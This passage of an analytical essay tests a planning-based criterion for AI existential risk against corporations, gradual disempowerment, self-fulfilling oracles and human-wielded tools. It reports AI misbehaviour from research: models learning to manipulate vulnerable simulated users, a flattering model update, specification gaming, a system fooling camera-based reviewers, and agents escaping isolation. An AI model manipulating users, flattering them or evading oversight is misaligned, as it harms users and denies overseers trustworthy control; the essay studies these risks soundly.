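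Markets can do great harm while working as usual. For example, they respond to hunger only if hungry people can pay for food. The economist Amartya Sen reported in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that during the Ethiopian famine of 1973, some food left Wollo, the worst-hit province, because people there had lost the income to buy it.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Corporations do plan, and most have strategic awareness, since their managers understand what money and political influence can do. Grace challenges the usual argument for existential risk from AI by restating it with "corporation" in place of "AI system". In this version, corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. It is hard to give them goals that match what people want, and one that pursues only revenue may serve people well until it has enough influence to harm them openly. Corporations can also do far more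 than any individual, so the argument implies that they should gradually gain control of the future.

Few people believe this conclusion. Grace accepts that the argument identifies real problems with corporations, but people don't generally expect those problems to kill everyone. She says that if the argument fails for corporations, it must be missing something.

One reply is that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million employees, or roughly one in 4,000 people worldwide. They don't all share the company's goals, so it has to spend money on managers, contracts and audits to keep them working together. Carlsmith similarly says corporations are limited by human abilities and guided by human values, in ways a corporation with no humans would not be.

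Grace anticipated replies of this kind: people may be able to rein corporations in because corporations are made of people, or corporations may not be clever or coherent enough to take over. If so, she says, the original argument has to include these conditions so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

She is right about this, and the gap is clear in Carlsmith's definitions. His standard for advanced capability is "the best humans", but Boeing can design a modern airliner, which no individual could. Read literally, the definition gives Boeing all three properties of an APS system, and Boeing is excluded only because it isn't an AI system. Carlsmith counts groups of people as human, and adds that this doesn't make them innocuous. A better condition would compare AI systems with the best human organizations, and would also depend on how far a system relies on people who can refuse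 to cooperate.

Stating the conditions also makes corporations' record less reassuring. If companies are fairly safe because they need people, they should become less safe as they replace those people.

Governments are a harder test than corporations. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, around ten times Walmart's revenue. Corporations may have a better record than governments partly because governments restrain them, for example by not allowing them to have the nuclear weapons that governments themselves have. That restraint was weak in the case of the East India Company. By 1803, according to William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019), the company had a private army of nearly 200,000 men, twice the size of the British army, and had taken control of much of India. The British government took over its territories in 1858.

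Governments have also carried out most of the mass killings discussed earlier, so groups of human planners can cause catastrophes. But no government has ruled the whole world or lasted forever, so their record supports the argument for catastrophic risk much better than the one for existential risk. That record might have been different if rulers had not needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers.

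### Getting what we measure

Some writers think people could lose control of the future even if no AI system ever sought power. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at improving things we can measure, but many things we care about are hard to measure. As AI systems do more of society's work, the easily measured goals may displace the ones that are hard to measure.

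A city might judge its police by the number of crimes people report. If there are 1,000 crimes a month and victims report 60% of them, the reported number is 600. Better policing might prevent 100 crimes, which would lower the reported number to 540. A more difficult complaint form might reduce the share that victims report to 45%, which would lower the number to 450 without preventing any crime. A system designed only to minimize the reported number would recommend the form, even if it did not have power as a goal and was no longer used after making the recommendation.

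People can correct a single mistake like this, but Christiano worries that they will gradually lose the ability to do so, as the systems that would alert them to problems also aim at measurable substitutes. Only half of his essay describes this kind of failure. In the other half, training produces influence-seeking patterns of behavior, which is much closer to Carlsmith's argument than to a counterexample.

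Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes companies that automate their management and begin to trade mostly with one another, because other automated companies make deals faster. Eventually they can supply one another without human workers or customers, and they use up resources that people need to survive. Critch thinks such a process may not depend on any particular company, because if one leaves, a competitor takes its place.

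By the end of Critch's story, people can't stop the companies, partly because the companies have defended their facilities well. This looks like keeping power against people's wishes, whether or not any AI system planned it. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance, on top of other risks, that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. This personal estimate is much higher than most.

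### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Its premise is that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems can't run without human work. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken.

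In the US, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their labor. If AI systems become better and cheaper at nearly every job, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to those that don't. Wages then stop being most people's source of income. Companies will also delegate decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers to AI, because people are too slow.

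Kulveit and colleagues distinguish losing influence relative to AI from losing the ability to meet basic needs. Whether the first leads to the second depends largely on resources in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose the economy grows 1,000-fold while people's share of its income falls from 100% to 1%. People then have ten times as much income as before, but the amount of land is the same. If people and automated companies spend the same share of their income on land, people can afford only 1% of it, and they may struggle to grow food despite their higher income.

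**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear too. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's chatbot sometimes behaved as a hostile, emotional character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in later models' training data. Another company's model could then play Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This did little damage, but it shows that a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

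Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and work in government offices. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay an order they think is wrong. A government that taxes AI companies and relies on automated police needs its citizens less. The closest existing comparison is with states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues say such states can ignore their citizens more easily.

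The evidence on oil is mixed. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil wealth tends to accompany less democracy, although Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. But oil states still need human soldiers and police, so their experience may understate the effect of automating those jobs.

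To protect people from the economy, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would help with poverty, but people would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Companies could also use their profits to influence elections and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think a failure in one system will tend to make the others worse, until people can't command resources or affect what happens. That loss of control could lead to extinction.

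The scenario doesn't require AI systems to conspire, and each may do what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues say that it need not be driven by any deliberate or "even agentic" action by AI. People and institutions following their own incentives would be enough.

"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes tracking how much of the economy AI controls, requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue and improving democratic procedures. It predicts that the limits on AI would mostly be stopgaps, because a country that adopted them alone would fall behind. It also says that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment altogether.

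### Would people let it happen?

In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why a politician couldn't win an election by promising to stop people from starving. The questions are fair because people would begin with nearly all the property and all the votes.

Kulveit and colleagues partly answer the question about shareholders with an example from the writer Beren Millidge. England's landowners were the richest people in the country before the industrial revolution but lost much of their power to entrepreneurs. Owning most of the wealth now therefore doesn't guarantee a large share of it later. But the landowners' descendants didn't starve, and the entrepreneurs who replaced them were also human. The question about politicians is harder to answer. Votes could matter less if elected leaders relied on AI systems to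 advise them and to draft and carry out laws, but the scenario depends on this happening before voters object.

Jedlička makes a broader version of this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. In their account, society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas past technologies have provoked protest, regulation and conflict. He expects the course of AI to branch, reverse or change suddenly as people react to it.

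Jedlička's argument makes the smooth decline less likely, since people probably wouldn't all stay passive, but it doesn't show that they would win the conflict. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance and give reasons why it might fail. Earlier opposition also often depended on leverage that AI might remove. Factory workers, for example, won shorter hours partly by going on strike, and a strike works only if the factory needs its workers.

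*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formalizes the point about leverage. Trade benefits both sides only while the AI needs people or cares about them. Otherwise, the AI loses some of what it wants with every unit of resources it leaves to people, however large the economy grows. Institutions protect people only while the AI's dependence on people, plus what it would lose in a conflict, outweighs the share of resources people need. The argument's one exception is laws that still bind after people have lost their leverage. The argument also assumes that the AI wants the resources people have, so it is less relevant to a world in which every system obeys its owner.

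Other critics doubt that obedient AI systems would let their owners drift into disaster. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people could deal with problems as they emerge, and that handing decisions to AI systems with good values could be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent. By its rough guess, gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A small group of people might well use automated armies to seize power long before humanity as a whole lost it.

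In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors says that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might not solve problems that require everyone to act together. If several countries in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make threats that nobody could withdraw. The co-author isn't sure which would happen and says much depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter, which nobody has good evidence on yet.

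*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates governments that keep responding to visible emergencies and lose the experts who could have prevented the next ones. In the simulation, people's ability to govern declines past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with some common safeguards. This result follows from Sahoo's assumptions, but the simulation gives little reason to believe the time estimates.

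People also disagree over what counts as losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. It also describes the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between AI dominating people (making them unable to get what they want) and AI deciding humanity's future in their place. In the milder version of gradual disempowerment, people are rich and AI decides the future. Kulveit and colleagues still count this as an enormous loss, but someone who cares mainly about living well might accept it.

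### Whole organizations or single systems?

If the criterion applies to whole organizations, it covers Carlsmith's automated company, however its designers divide up the work, and governments that plan mass killings. But it also covers bakeries, charities and school boards, nearly all of which are harmless. This reading makes the criterion even broader, yet it still misses the market that displaces people in gradual disempowerment. Every company and government in that scenario plans, but the market as a whole doesn't, and removing any one company would change very little.

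The criterion is too narrow if it applies only to single AI systems. A developer could build a dangerous planner out of modules that are each judged harmless. No single system would be responsible for gradual disempowerment either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this risk as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. Gradual disempowerment would be a more serious counterexample than antibiotic resistance because the possible harm is existential.

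The strength of this counterexample depends on whether the AI systems involved could do without planning. If all AI systems followed fixed routines, they could still take most people's jobs, but human owners and officials would control them, and the likely result would be extreme inequality. For humanity as a whole to lose control, AI systems would probably have to run companies, choose investments and draft laws. Carlsmith expects broad planners to be useful for this kind of work, so a realistic version of the story includes many AI planners, though none of them has to seek power in ways its owner didn't intend.

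This challenges Carlsmith's focus on power-seeking more than it challenges the role of planning. Kulveit and colleagues argue that systems that don't seek power are still hard to correct, because people who profit from them or fear falling behind without them will resist changes. AI companies, for example, already have an incentive to oppose some regulation to protect future profits.

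## Predictors and plan-writing oracles that steer outcomes through their readers

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It can change the world through its readers, because people usually ask questions when they intend to act on the answers. An oracle can't itself hire anyone, spend money or send commands to a machine, so it seems much safer than a system that runs companies and drafts laws. Several researchers have proposed building oracles instead of agents.

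Two kinds of oracle are test cases for the planning criterion: a forecaster, which may steer events without planning to, and an oracle that writes plans for other people but never carries them out.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and later looks wrong because the measures worked.

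A performative prediction is stable if it is still the best one for the data that result when people act on it. It is optimal if no other prediction would have a lower average error, counting the effect that each prediction would have on the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose that when a forecaster announces a probability q of heads, the real probability r is 0.6 + 0.2q. If we count heads as 1 and tails as 0, the average squared error is

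r(1 − r) + (q − r)².

The first term measures how unpredictable the coin is, and the second how far the forecast is from the truth.

| Announced chance of heads | Real chance | Unpredictability | Forecaster's mistake | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

If announcing that a coin has a 1/2 + θ probability of landing heads makes the actual probability 1/2 + μ + εθ, the stable forecast, which matches the probability it produces, has θ = μ/(1 − ε). The optimal forecast, which has the lowest expected error, has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecast is 75% and the optimal one is 83.3%. The optimal forecast is false, but it has a lower error because announcing it makes the coin more predictable. The two forecasts differ whenever the announcement has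 any effect, so a forecaster whose only goal is accuracy may do better by announcing something untrue.

Developers often retrain a model when its forecasts stop matching the data. A forecaster who starts at 70% would see heads 74% of the time, announce 74%, see 74.8%, and gradually approach the stable forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this if the error measure is well behaved and outcomes don't respond too strongly to the model. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal predictions are also close together. Without those conditions, retraining may never converge, or may converge on a bad prediction. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which it converges on the prediction with the highest error.

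Stability is therefore a weak guarantee. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable forecast as one that the data it produces can't refute, and several very different forecasts may fit that description.

### Three true answers about one startup

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. A low forecast will scare them off and discourage her staff, while a high one will bring in money and effort. In his example, a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would be accurate if the oracle announced it.

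The 80% forecast is unstable. If readers took it to mean 81%, the real chance would be about 81.2%, and repeated updates to the forecast would raise the chance to 90%. If they took it to mean 79%, the updates would lower it to 10%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are stable because small differences near them shrink with each update.

If an event has probability p after readers react to a forecast of p, the forecast's average squared error is p(1 − p). Heitzig's formula for how readers react also covers forecasts that differ from the resulting probability, including 0 and 1.

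| Announced chance of success | Real chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

An oracle that picked the true forecast with the lowest error would never announce 80%, although the founder would much rather have an 80% chance than a 10% one. This rule favors predictable outcomes, whether good or bad. It gives the oracle no reason to prefer 90% to 10%, so an accident of training could decide whether the startup succeeds. If the oracle didn't have to tell the truth, it could lower its error further by announcing 0% or 100%.

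An oracle that compares possible announcements by their predicted effect on its score is an agentic planner by Carlsmith's definition, since he allows that a system's only actions may be answers. But training could instead give an oracle a habit of sounding confident because confident answers had scored well. That oracle wouldn't be planning, but the founder could end up with the same 10% chance.

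### Hidden incentives in training

Most forecasting models learn from past data, which their answers can't affect. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied programs whose answers do affect the data they see later. They call an incentive hidden if the program doesn't act on it, and they designed two small tests to see when programs with hidden incentives start to act on them.

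In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for each is 0. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. In the other test, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set this program to maximize only its current reward, so it should always defect.

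Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never sacrificed current performance for future gains. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Programs that happened to make later rounds easier scored well and were copied. With large populations, the programs often failed both tests.

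None of the programs looked ahead, and nobody changed what counted as a good score. Selection among the copies was enough to produce behavior that looked like investing in the future. Even a Q-learning program with no selection among copies kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three runs out of five. Its cooperative moves had usually followed other cooperative moves, so they looked more profitable than they were.

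Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and people who disliked the top article used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience and its interests faster. The researchers built both responses into the simulation, so it doesn't measure how strong they are in a real news service.

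The researchers tried moving each program to a different copy of its environment every round, so that another program would benefit from any investment. This nearly eliminated the problem in most versions of the two small tests but didn't work in the news simulation.

Later work found similar behavior in language models. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had caused the model to flatter people, and said that a new reward based on users' ratings may have contributed. In both cases the reward depended directly on how people reacted to the answers, so the incentive was fairly easy to see.

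### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes an oracle that gains nothing by influencing its readers. Most of the time, the operators shut it down with a reward of zero and only then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, they hide the answer from everyone, including themselves, and an automatic system rewards the oracle for accuracy once the outcome is known.

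If the oracle answers o and the true value turns out to be F, its reward when the answer is hidden is −(F − o)². On average, this is highest when o is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers can't raise the reward, because it is always zero when someone reads the answer.

To test the idea, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have stayed correct after people read it, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody read, but not for those that people read.

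The design assumes that the automatic system is hard to fool and that the oracle cares only about its reward for the current question. People must also be able to find out the correct answer when the oracle's answer is hidden. To ask whether a drug works, for example, they must be willing to test it without having seen the forecast. They also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first may then predict a world in which people have read the second answer. That could be hard to ensure because, as *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out, building one oracle is evidence that people could build others.

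Heitzig objects that the answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, although the people asking know that they will. In his startup example, the chance of success is 40% if the oracle stays silent, so this design would announce 40%. After the investors read that, the real chance would be about 31%.

The objection matters less when people want a warning. A health ministry may want to know how many people will fall ill if it does nothing, and the forecast is still useful if the ministry then acts and fewer people fall ill. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about predictions of future risks. It also describes a version of the design in which the hidden answers occur only in the oracle's model of the world, so the operators never have to discard a real one. But the effect of the forecast is a large part of what the founder needs to know.

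### Training that ignores consequences

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious oracle called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that might explain a fixed dataset, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system keeps no memory between questions. The researchers want it to understand the world without having goals in it.

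They accept that such a system would still affect the world through its users. If it optimized for the long-term accuracy of its predictions, it might make the world more predictable. Even a system optimized only to be correct might have several self-fulfilling answers to choose from. Their 2025 design could avoid this by predicting what would happen if the answer had no effect, much as Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest.

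*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a follow-up by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), lets the system predict the effects of its own answers but restricts how developers train it. Developers may not use anything that happens because people used an answer to reward or penalize the system, or to choose which version of the system to keep. They may record what happened as evidence, but only in the data for a later training run. This rules out the kind of selection among copies that revealed the hidden incentives in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

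In the startup case, the predictor would estimate the effects of announcing 10%, 80% or 90%. Separate software would then choose which figure to release, using written rules that people can inspect. The choice would still affect the founder, but the people who wrote the rules would have made it, and she could ask them why.

The 2026 design also tries to keep the system from picking up human goals by imitating human writing. It treats most text as a record that somebody made a claim. If a text says that a bridge is safe, the system takes it as a fact that the author wrote this, and has to estimate separately whether the bridge is safe.

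Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident when the harm would require either many coordinated wrong answers or extremely wrong ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training makes some predictors more likely than others, and let C be the most that training could multiply that share. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. For example, if one predictor in a million is dangerous and training could make dangerous predictors at most 100 times more common, the probability is at most one in 10,000.

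Those two numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The argument shows what must be true for the predictor to be safe, and gives some reasons to think it is. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, people with harmful aims, or interactions between several predictors. The researchers have also specified what converting text into records must achieve, but they haven't yet provided a method.

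Competition may favor predictors that steer outcomes even if no training run breaks the training rule. A company can refuse to reward its predictor for the effects of its answers, but its customers will still notice those effects. If investors prefer the oracle whose forecasts come true most often, and one company's oracle tends to make confident, self-fulfilling forecasts, that company will grow and others will copy its methods. Regulators or large buyers might prevent this by judging predictors on questions whose outcomes don't depend on the forecast.

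### Answering with a range

Heitzig suggests that the oracle report a range of probabilities when several answers could come true, so that it doesn't have to choose one. A fixed rule determines the range. In a simple version, the oracle first estimates the probability if it gave no answer, then the probability if it announced that first estimate, and so on. For the startup, this produces 40%, 31%, 23% and eventually 10%, and the oracle reports "10% to 40%".

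This works if giving people a range never leads to a result outside those that giving them a single number from it would produce. The range is then the smallest one that stays true after people read it, however they narrow it down. If the answer doesn't affect the outcome, the range shrinks to a single number.

People don't always react so conveniently. In Heitzig's fuller example, a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls her chance of success back toward 40%. If the oracle may report a range with gaps, the rule then gives every value from 10% to about 26%, plus a few scattered values up to 40%. A different version of the rule includes every self-fulfilling forecast and reports 10% to 90%, and she would have about a 41% chance of success if she were told that range.

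The method requires the oracle to know how people would react to answers it never gives. Mistakes about these reactions are hard to correct with data, because the oracle announces only one answer. Heitzig leaves this problem open.

The result also depends heavily on the starting point. If the startup had an 82% chance when the oracle stayed silent, the same rule would report 82% to 90%, because 82% is on the other side of the precarious forecast. Silence may not be neutral, since investors might take an oracle's refusal to answer as bad news. The rule leaves the oracle no choice, but somebody still has to decide what silence means and which version of the rule to use.

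### Tools that only display a plan

A founder may care more about improving her chance of success than about knowing what it is, and if she asks an oracle what to do, its answer is a plan. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that asking their Scientist AI for plans could bring back some of the risks they wanted to avoid, even if the AI were not rewarded when the plans succeeded.

By Carlsmith's definition, an oracle is a planner if it writes a business plan because of what will happen when people read it, while a language model that merely continues a prompt is not. Both could produce the same document, and a founder who followed it would get the same results in either case. Anyone who had only the document would have trouble applying the criterion.

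Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that powerful AI could work like Google Maps, which finds a good route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. He called such a system a tool. A tool works out which action would most increase some quantity, then shows people the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent does the same calculation and then takes the action. Karnofsky thought that discussions of AI risk had neglected tools, which seemed useful and much safer than agents.

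The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a powerful tool could cause trouble in two ways. It might find a solution that satisfies the user's request but isn't what the user intended. A sufficiently sophisticated program might also have to plan its own search, for example by getting more computing power, and could then start acting before it had shown the user anything.

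Bostrom illustrates the first problem with an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002), who used an evolutionary search to design an electronic circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. The winning circuit looked as if it shouldn't work, but it turned out to be a radio receiver that picked up and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The search had no goal beyond a high score and no way to act outside the experiment, but it still produced a circuit that relied on signals the researchers hadn't thought of.

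That circuit was harmless, and the researchers could take it apart to see how it worked. The second problem is more speculative. Most route-planning and crew-scheduling programs work without managing their own hardware, and an operator can limit a search to a fixed amount of computing time. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their intended isolation in July 2026, but they had software tools, which a system that only displays text would lack.

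### Danger in the plan itself

In a 2021 discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested a system that describes the best plan for a hypothetical situation. It would have to reason about consequences, but it wouldn't choose its words to achieve a goal of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this removed little of the danger. He argued that the dangerous part is the search that finds a plan strong enough to reach a very difficult goal, and that it matters less whether the machine or a person then carries out the plan.

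Suppose a government asks an oracle how to reduce malaria. The oracle scores each plan by the number of cases left after ten years.

| Plan | Cases left | Effect missing from the score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand out bed nets | 400,000 | None |
| Nets, spraying and vaccines | 90,000 | Higher taxes |
| Drain every wetland | 20,000 | Fisheries and wildlife destroyed |
| Put the army in charge and ban travel | 5,000 | Elections canceled |

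A weak search that finds only the first two plans recommends nets, spraying and vaccines, but a stronger search that finds all four recommends military rule because that plan has the best score. The stronger search has no goal of gaining power, and it wouldn't be in command under military rule.

Rob Bensinger, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more general argument in 2023. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that would achieve a very hard goal, such as building a working computer copy of a human brain, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. He thinks carrying out the plan would almost certainly kill everyone, because most such plans involve gathering enormous resources and removing anything in the way. On this view, instrumental convergence applies to plans as well as to the agents that make them.

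Thorstad's example of the old lady suggests a reply, since people don't choose what to do by drawing from a list of all possible actions. An oracle that learned from human writing would mostly propose the kinds of plans people do, which follow many unwritten rules, such as not killing the neighbors.

Whether this reply works may depend on how hard the goal is. Suppose 99% of the plans an oracle considers are like human plans and 1% come from a much broader search. If half of each kind would achieve an easy goal, only 1% of the successful plans come from the broader search. Now suppose a harder goal that only one in a million human-like plans would achieve, compared with one in a thousand from the broader search. With the same mixture of plans, about 91% of the successful ones now come from the broader search.

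These numbers are made up, and the broader plans might be mostly harmless, but the example shows why learning from people offers less protection when developers also select for success at things people can't do. Rewarding success made specification gaming more common in tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues.

A developer could also limit the oracle to plans that people have written. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe such an oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers people already think are safe. For example, it might pick the most promising of several research projects. The funder would support that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

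This protects readers only while they consider one answer at a time. If an answer can be any of 32 safe messages, two answers together can express 1,024, and people may not have checked every combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want people to settle the reward for each answer before asking for the next one. A more basic limit is that the oracle can't suggest a project nobody has thought of, which is what people would most want from a powerful search.

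### What a reader can check

Some dangerous plans are hard to recognize, unlike military rule, which the government in the malaria example would presumably reject at once. Human review works well when checking a plan is much easier than finding it. Engineers could run Claude's proposed drives through a virtual copy of the Perseverance rover before sending them to the real one. A mathematician can check a proof she could never have found. But no one can run a copy of a national economy for 20 years before adopting a plan for it.

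Length is one obstacle to checking a plan. If a reader has a 99% chance of understanding each step, and the steps are independent, she has about a 37% chance of understanding all of a 100-step plan. For a 1,000-step plan, her chance is about one in 23,000. She can judge the plan by its summary, but she has to trust whatever wrote the summary to mention anything she would object to.

Better summaries won't help if the evidence itself is misleading. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) describe an AI system that controls the machinery of a vault holding a diamond. People judge the system's plans by the predicted footage from a security camera. A plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera would look perfect to them, even if a thief then took the diamond. The system may have predicted the theft, but the people never see that prediction. Bengio and colleagues try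 to solve this by making their predictor state its reasons in ordinary sentences whose probabilities must be consistent with one another. They acknowledge that it might still have knowledge it can't put into words.

Reviewers can also make matters worse if developers train an oracle on their approval. Suppose one plan in ten has a serious flaw, and reviewers approve every plan in which they find none. If they catch 95% of the flaws, about 0.6% of the approved plans are flawed. If they catch only 20%, about 8% are. An oracle trained on these approvals will learn to avoid only the flaws that reviewers notice, so the share they catch is likely to fall even if they are as careful as before.

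A second AI system could estimate how likely each plan is to cause a particular harm. Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI this way, as a guardrail for other systems. A minister who can't follow a thousand-step plan can still understand "a 30% chance of famine", but only if someone thinks to ask about famine. Searching through many plans also makes it more likely that the guardrail will approve a harmful one. If it wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, a search that tries a million harmful plans will find about 100 that it approves. Bengio and colleagues recognize this danger, especially when a goal is hard to achieve safely, and propose detecting such loopholes and rejecting plans when the guardrail is uncertain.

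Even readers who could check a plan may stop doing so. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that competition will tend to turn tools into agents, for much the same reason that Carlsmith expects companies to replace human reviewers. If a company kept its managers but they approved the oracle's plans without reading them, the oracle would be much like Carlsmith's automated chief executive, with the managers carrying out its plans.

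Managers who reject few plans may have stopped reading them, or the plans may be good. The company can check by occasionally inserting a plan with a serious flaw and seeing whether anyone objects. This test can show that the managers are paying attention, but it covers only flaws that someone at the company knows how to write. Managers who pass it might still fail to recognize a dangerous plan from a system that understands the business better than they do.

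## Dangerous tools in human hands

Checking an oracle's plans protects others only if the people checking want to avoid harm, and some users want to cause it. These users bring their own goal and perhaps their own plan, so they may need an AI system only for a step they can't do themselves. If the ability to do that step could lead to a catastrophe, it would be enough to make the system dangerous, whether or not the system plans.

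*Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts arguments about AI risk, found eight speakers who hold an extreme version of this view. They say AI systems are tools with no will of their own, so any danger to civilization comes from the people who use them. The planning criterion has a problem even if only some of the danger comes from users.

### A paperclip machine with an ambitious owner

In Bostrom's best-known example, a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world and turns everything in it, including people, into paperclips. Suppose instead that the system is superb at engineering and production but does no strategic planning and doesn't understand what power over people would bring. Its owner does understand, and she does the planning herself. She breaks her plan into steps the machine can do, decides when to act and when to wait, hides the project from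 regulators, and builds more machines as her power grows. If she succeeds, everyone else permanently loses control of the future, as in Bostrom's version.

The machine has only the first of Carlsmith's three properties, advanced capability, and its owner supplies the planning and the strategic awareness. The properties may not be this easy to separate. Carlsmith's examples of powerful skills include military and political strategy, and it is hard to see how a system could beat the best human strategists without planning. But Carlsmith also warns against assuming that AI systems will need an ability for a task because humans use it, since his impression is that people have a poor record with such predictions. It wasn't clear, for example, that the early language models that wrote code did any high-level planning, though people might have expected complex code to require it. Skill at engineering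 or hacking might likewise arrive before strategic awareness.

### Bombs and Stuxnet

A hydrogen bomb has no objectives and no model of the world, yet a few thousand of them could kill billions of people. The example can't refute a claim about AI systems, because a bomb isn't one, but it shows that a tool can be enormously destructive when people provide the objectives and the planning. A defender of the criterion has to explain why an AI tool would be different.

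Stuxnet is a closer comparison because it was software. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. Kim Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014) describes how it sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. It may have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

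The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the attackers couldn't direct the Stuxnet worm once it was inside. They had to study the plant beforehand and write their decisions into the code. The worm checked whether it had reached the right equipment and left other machines running normally, unlike NotPetya, which wrecked computers far from its target. The attackers had done the patient planning, though someone watching Stuxnet might have attributed it to the worm itself.

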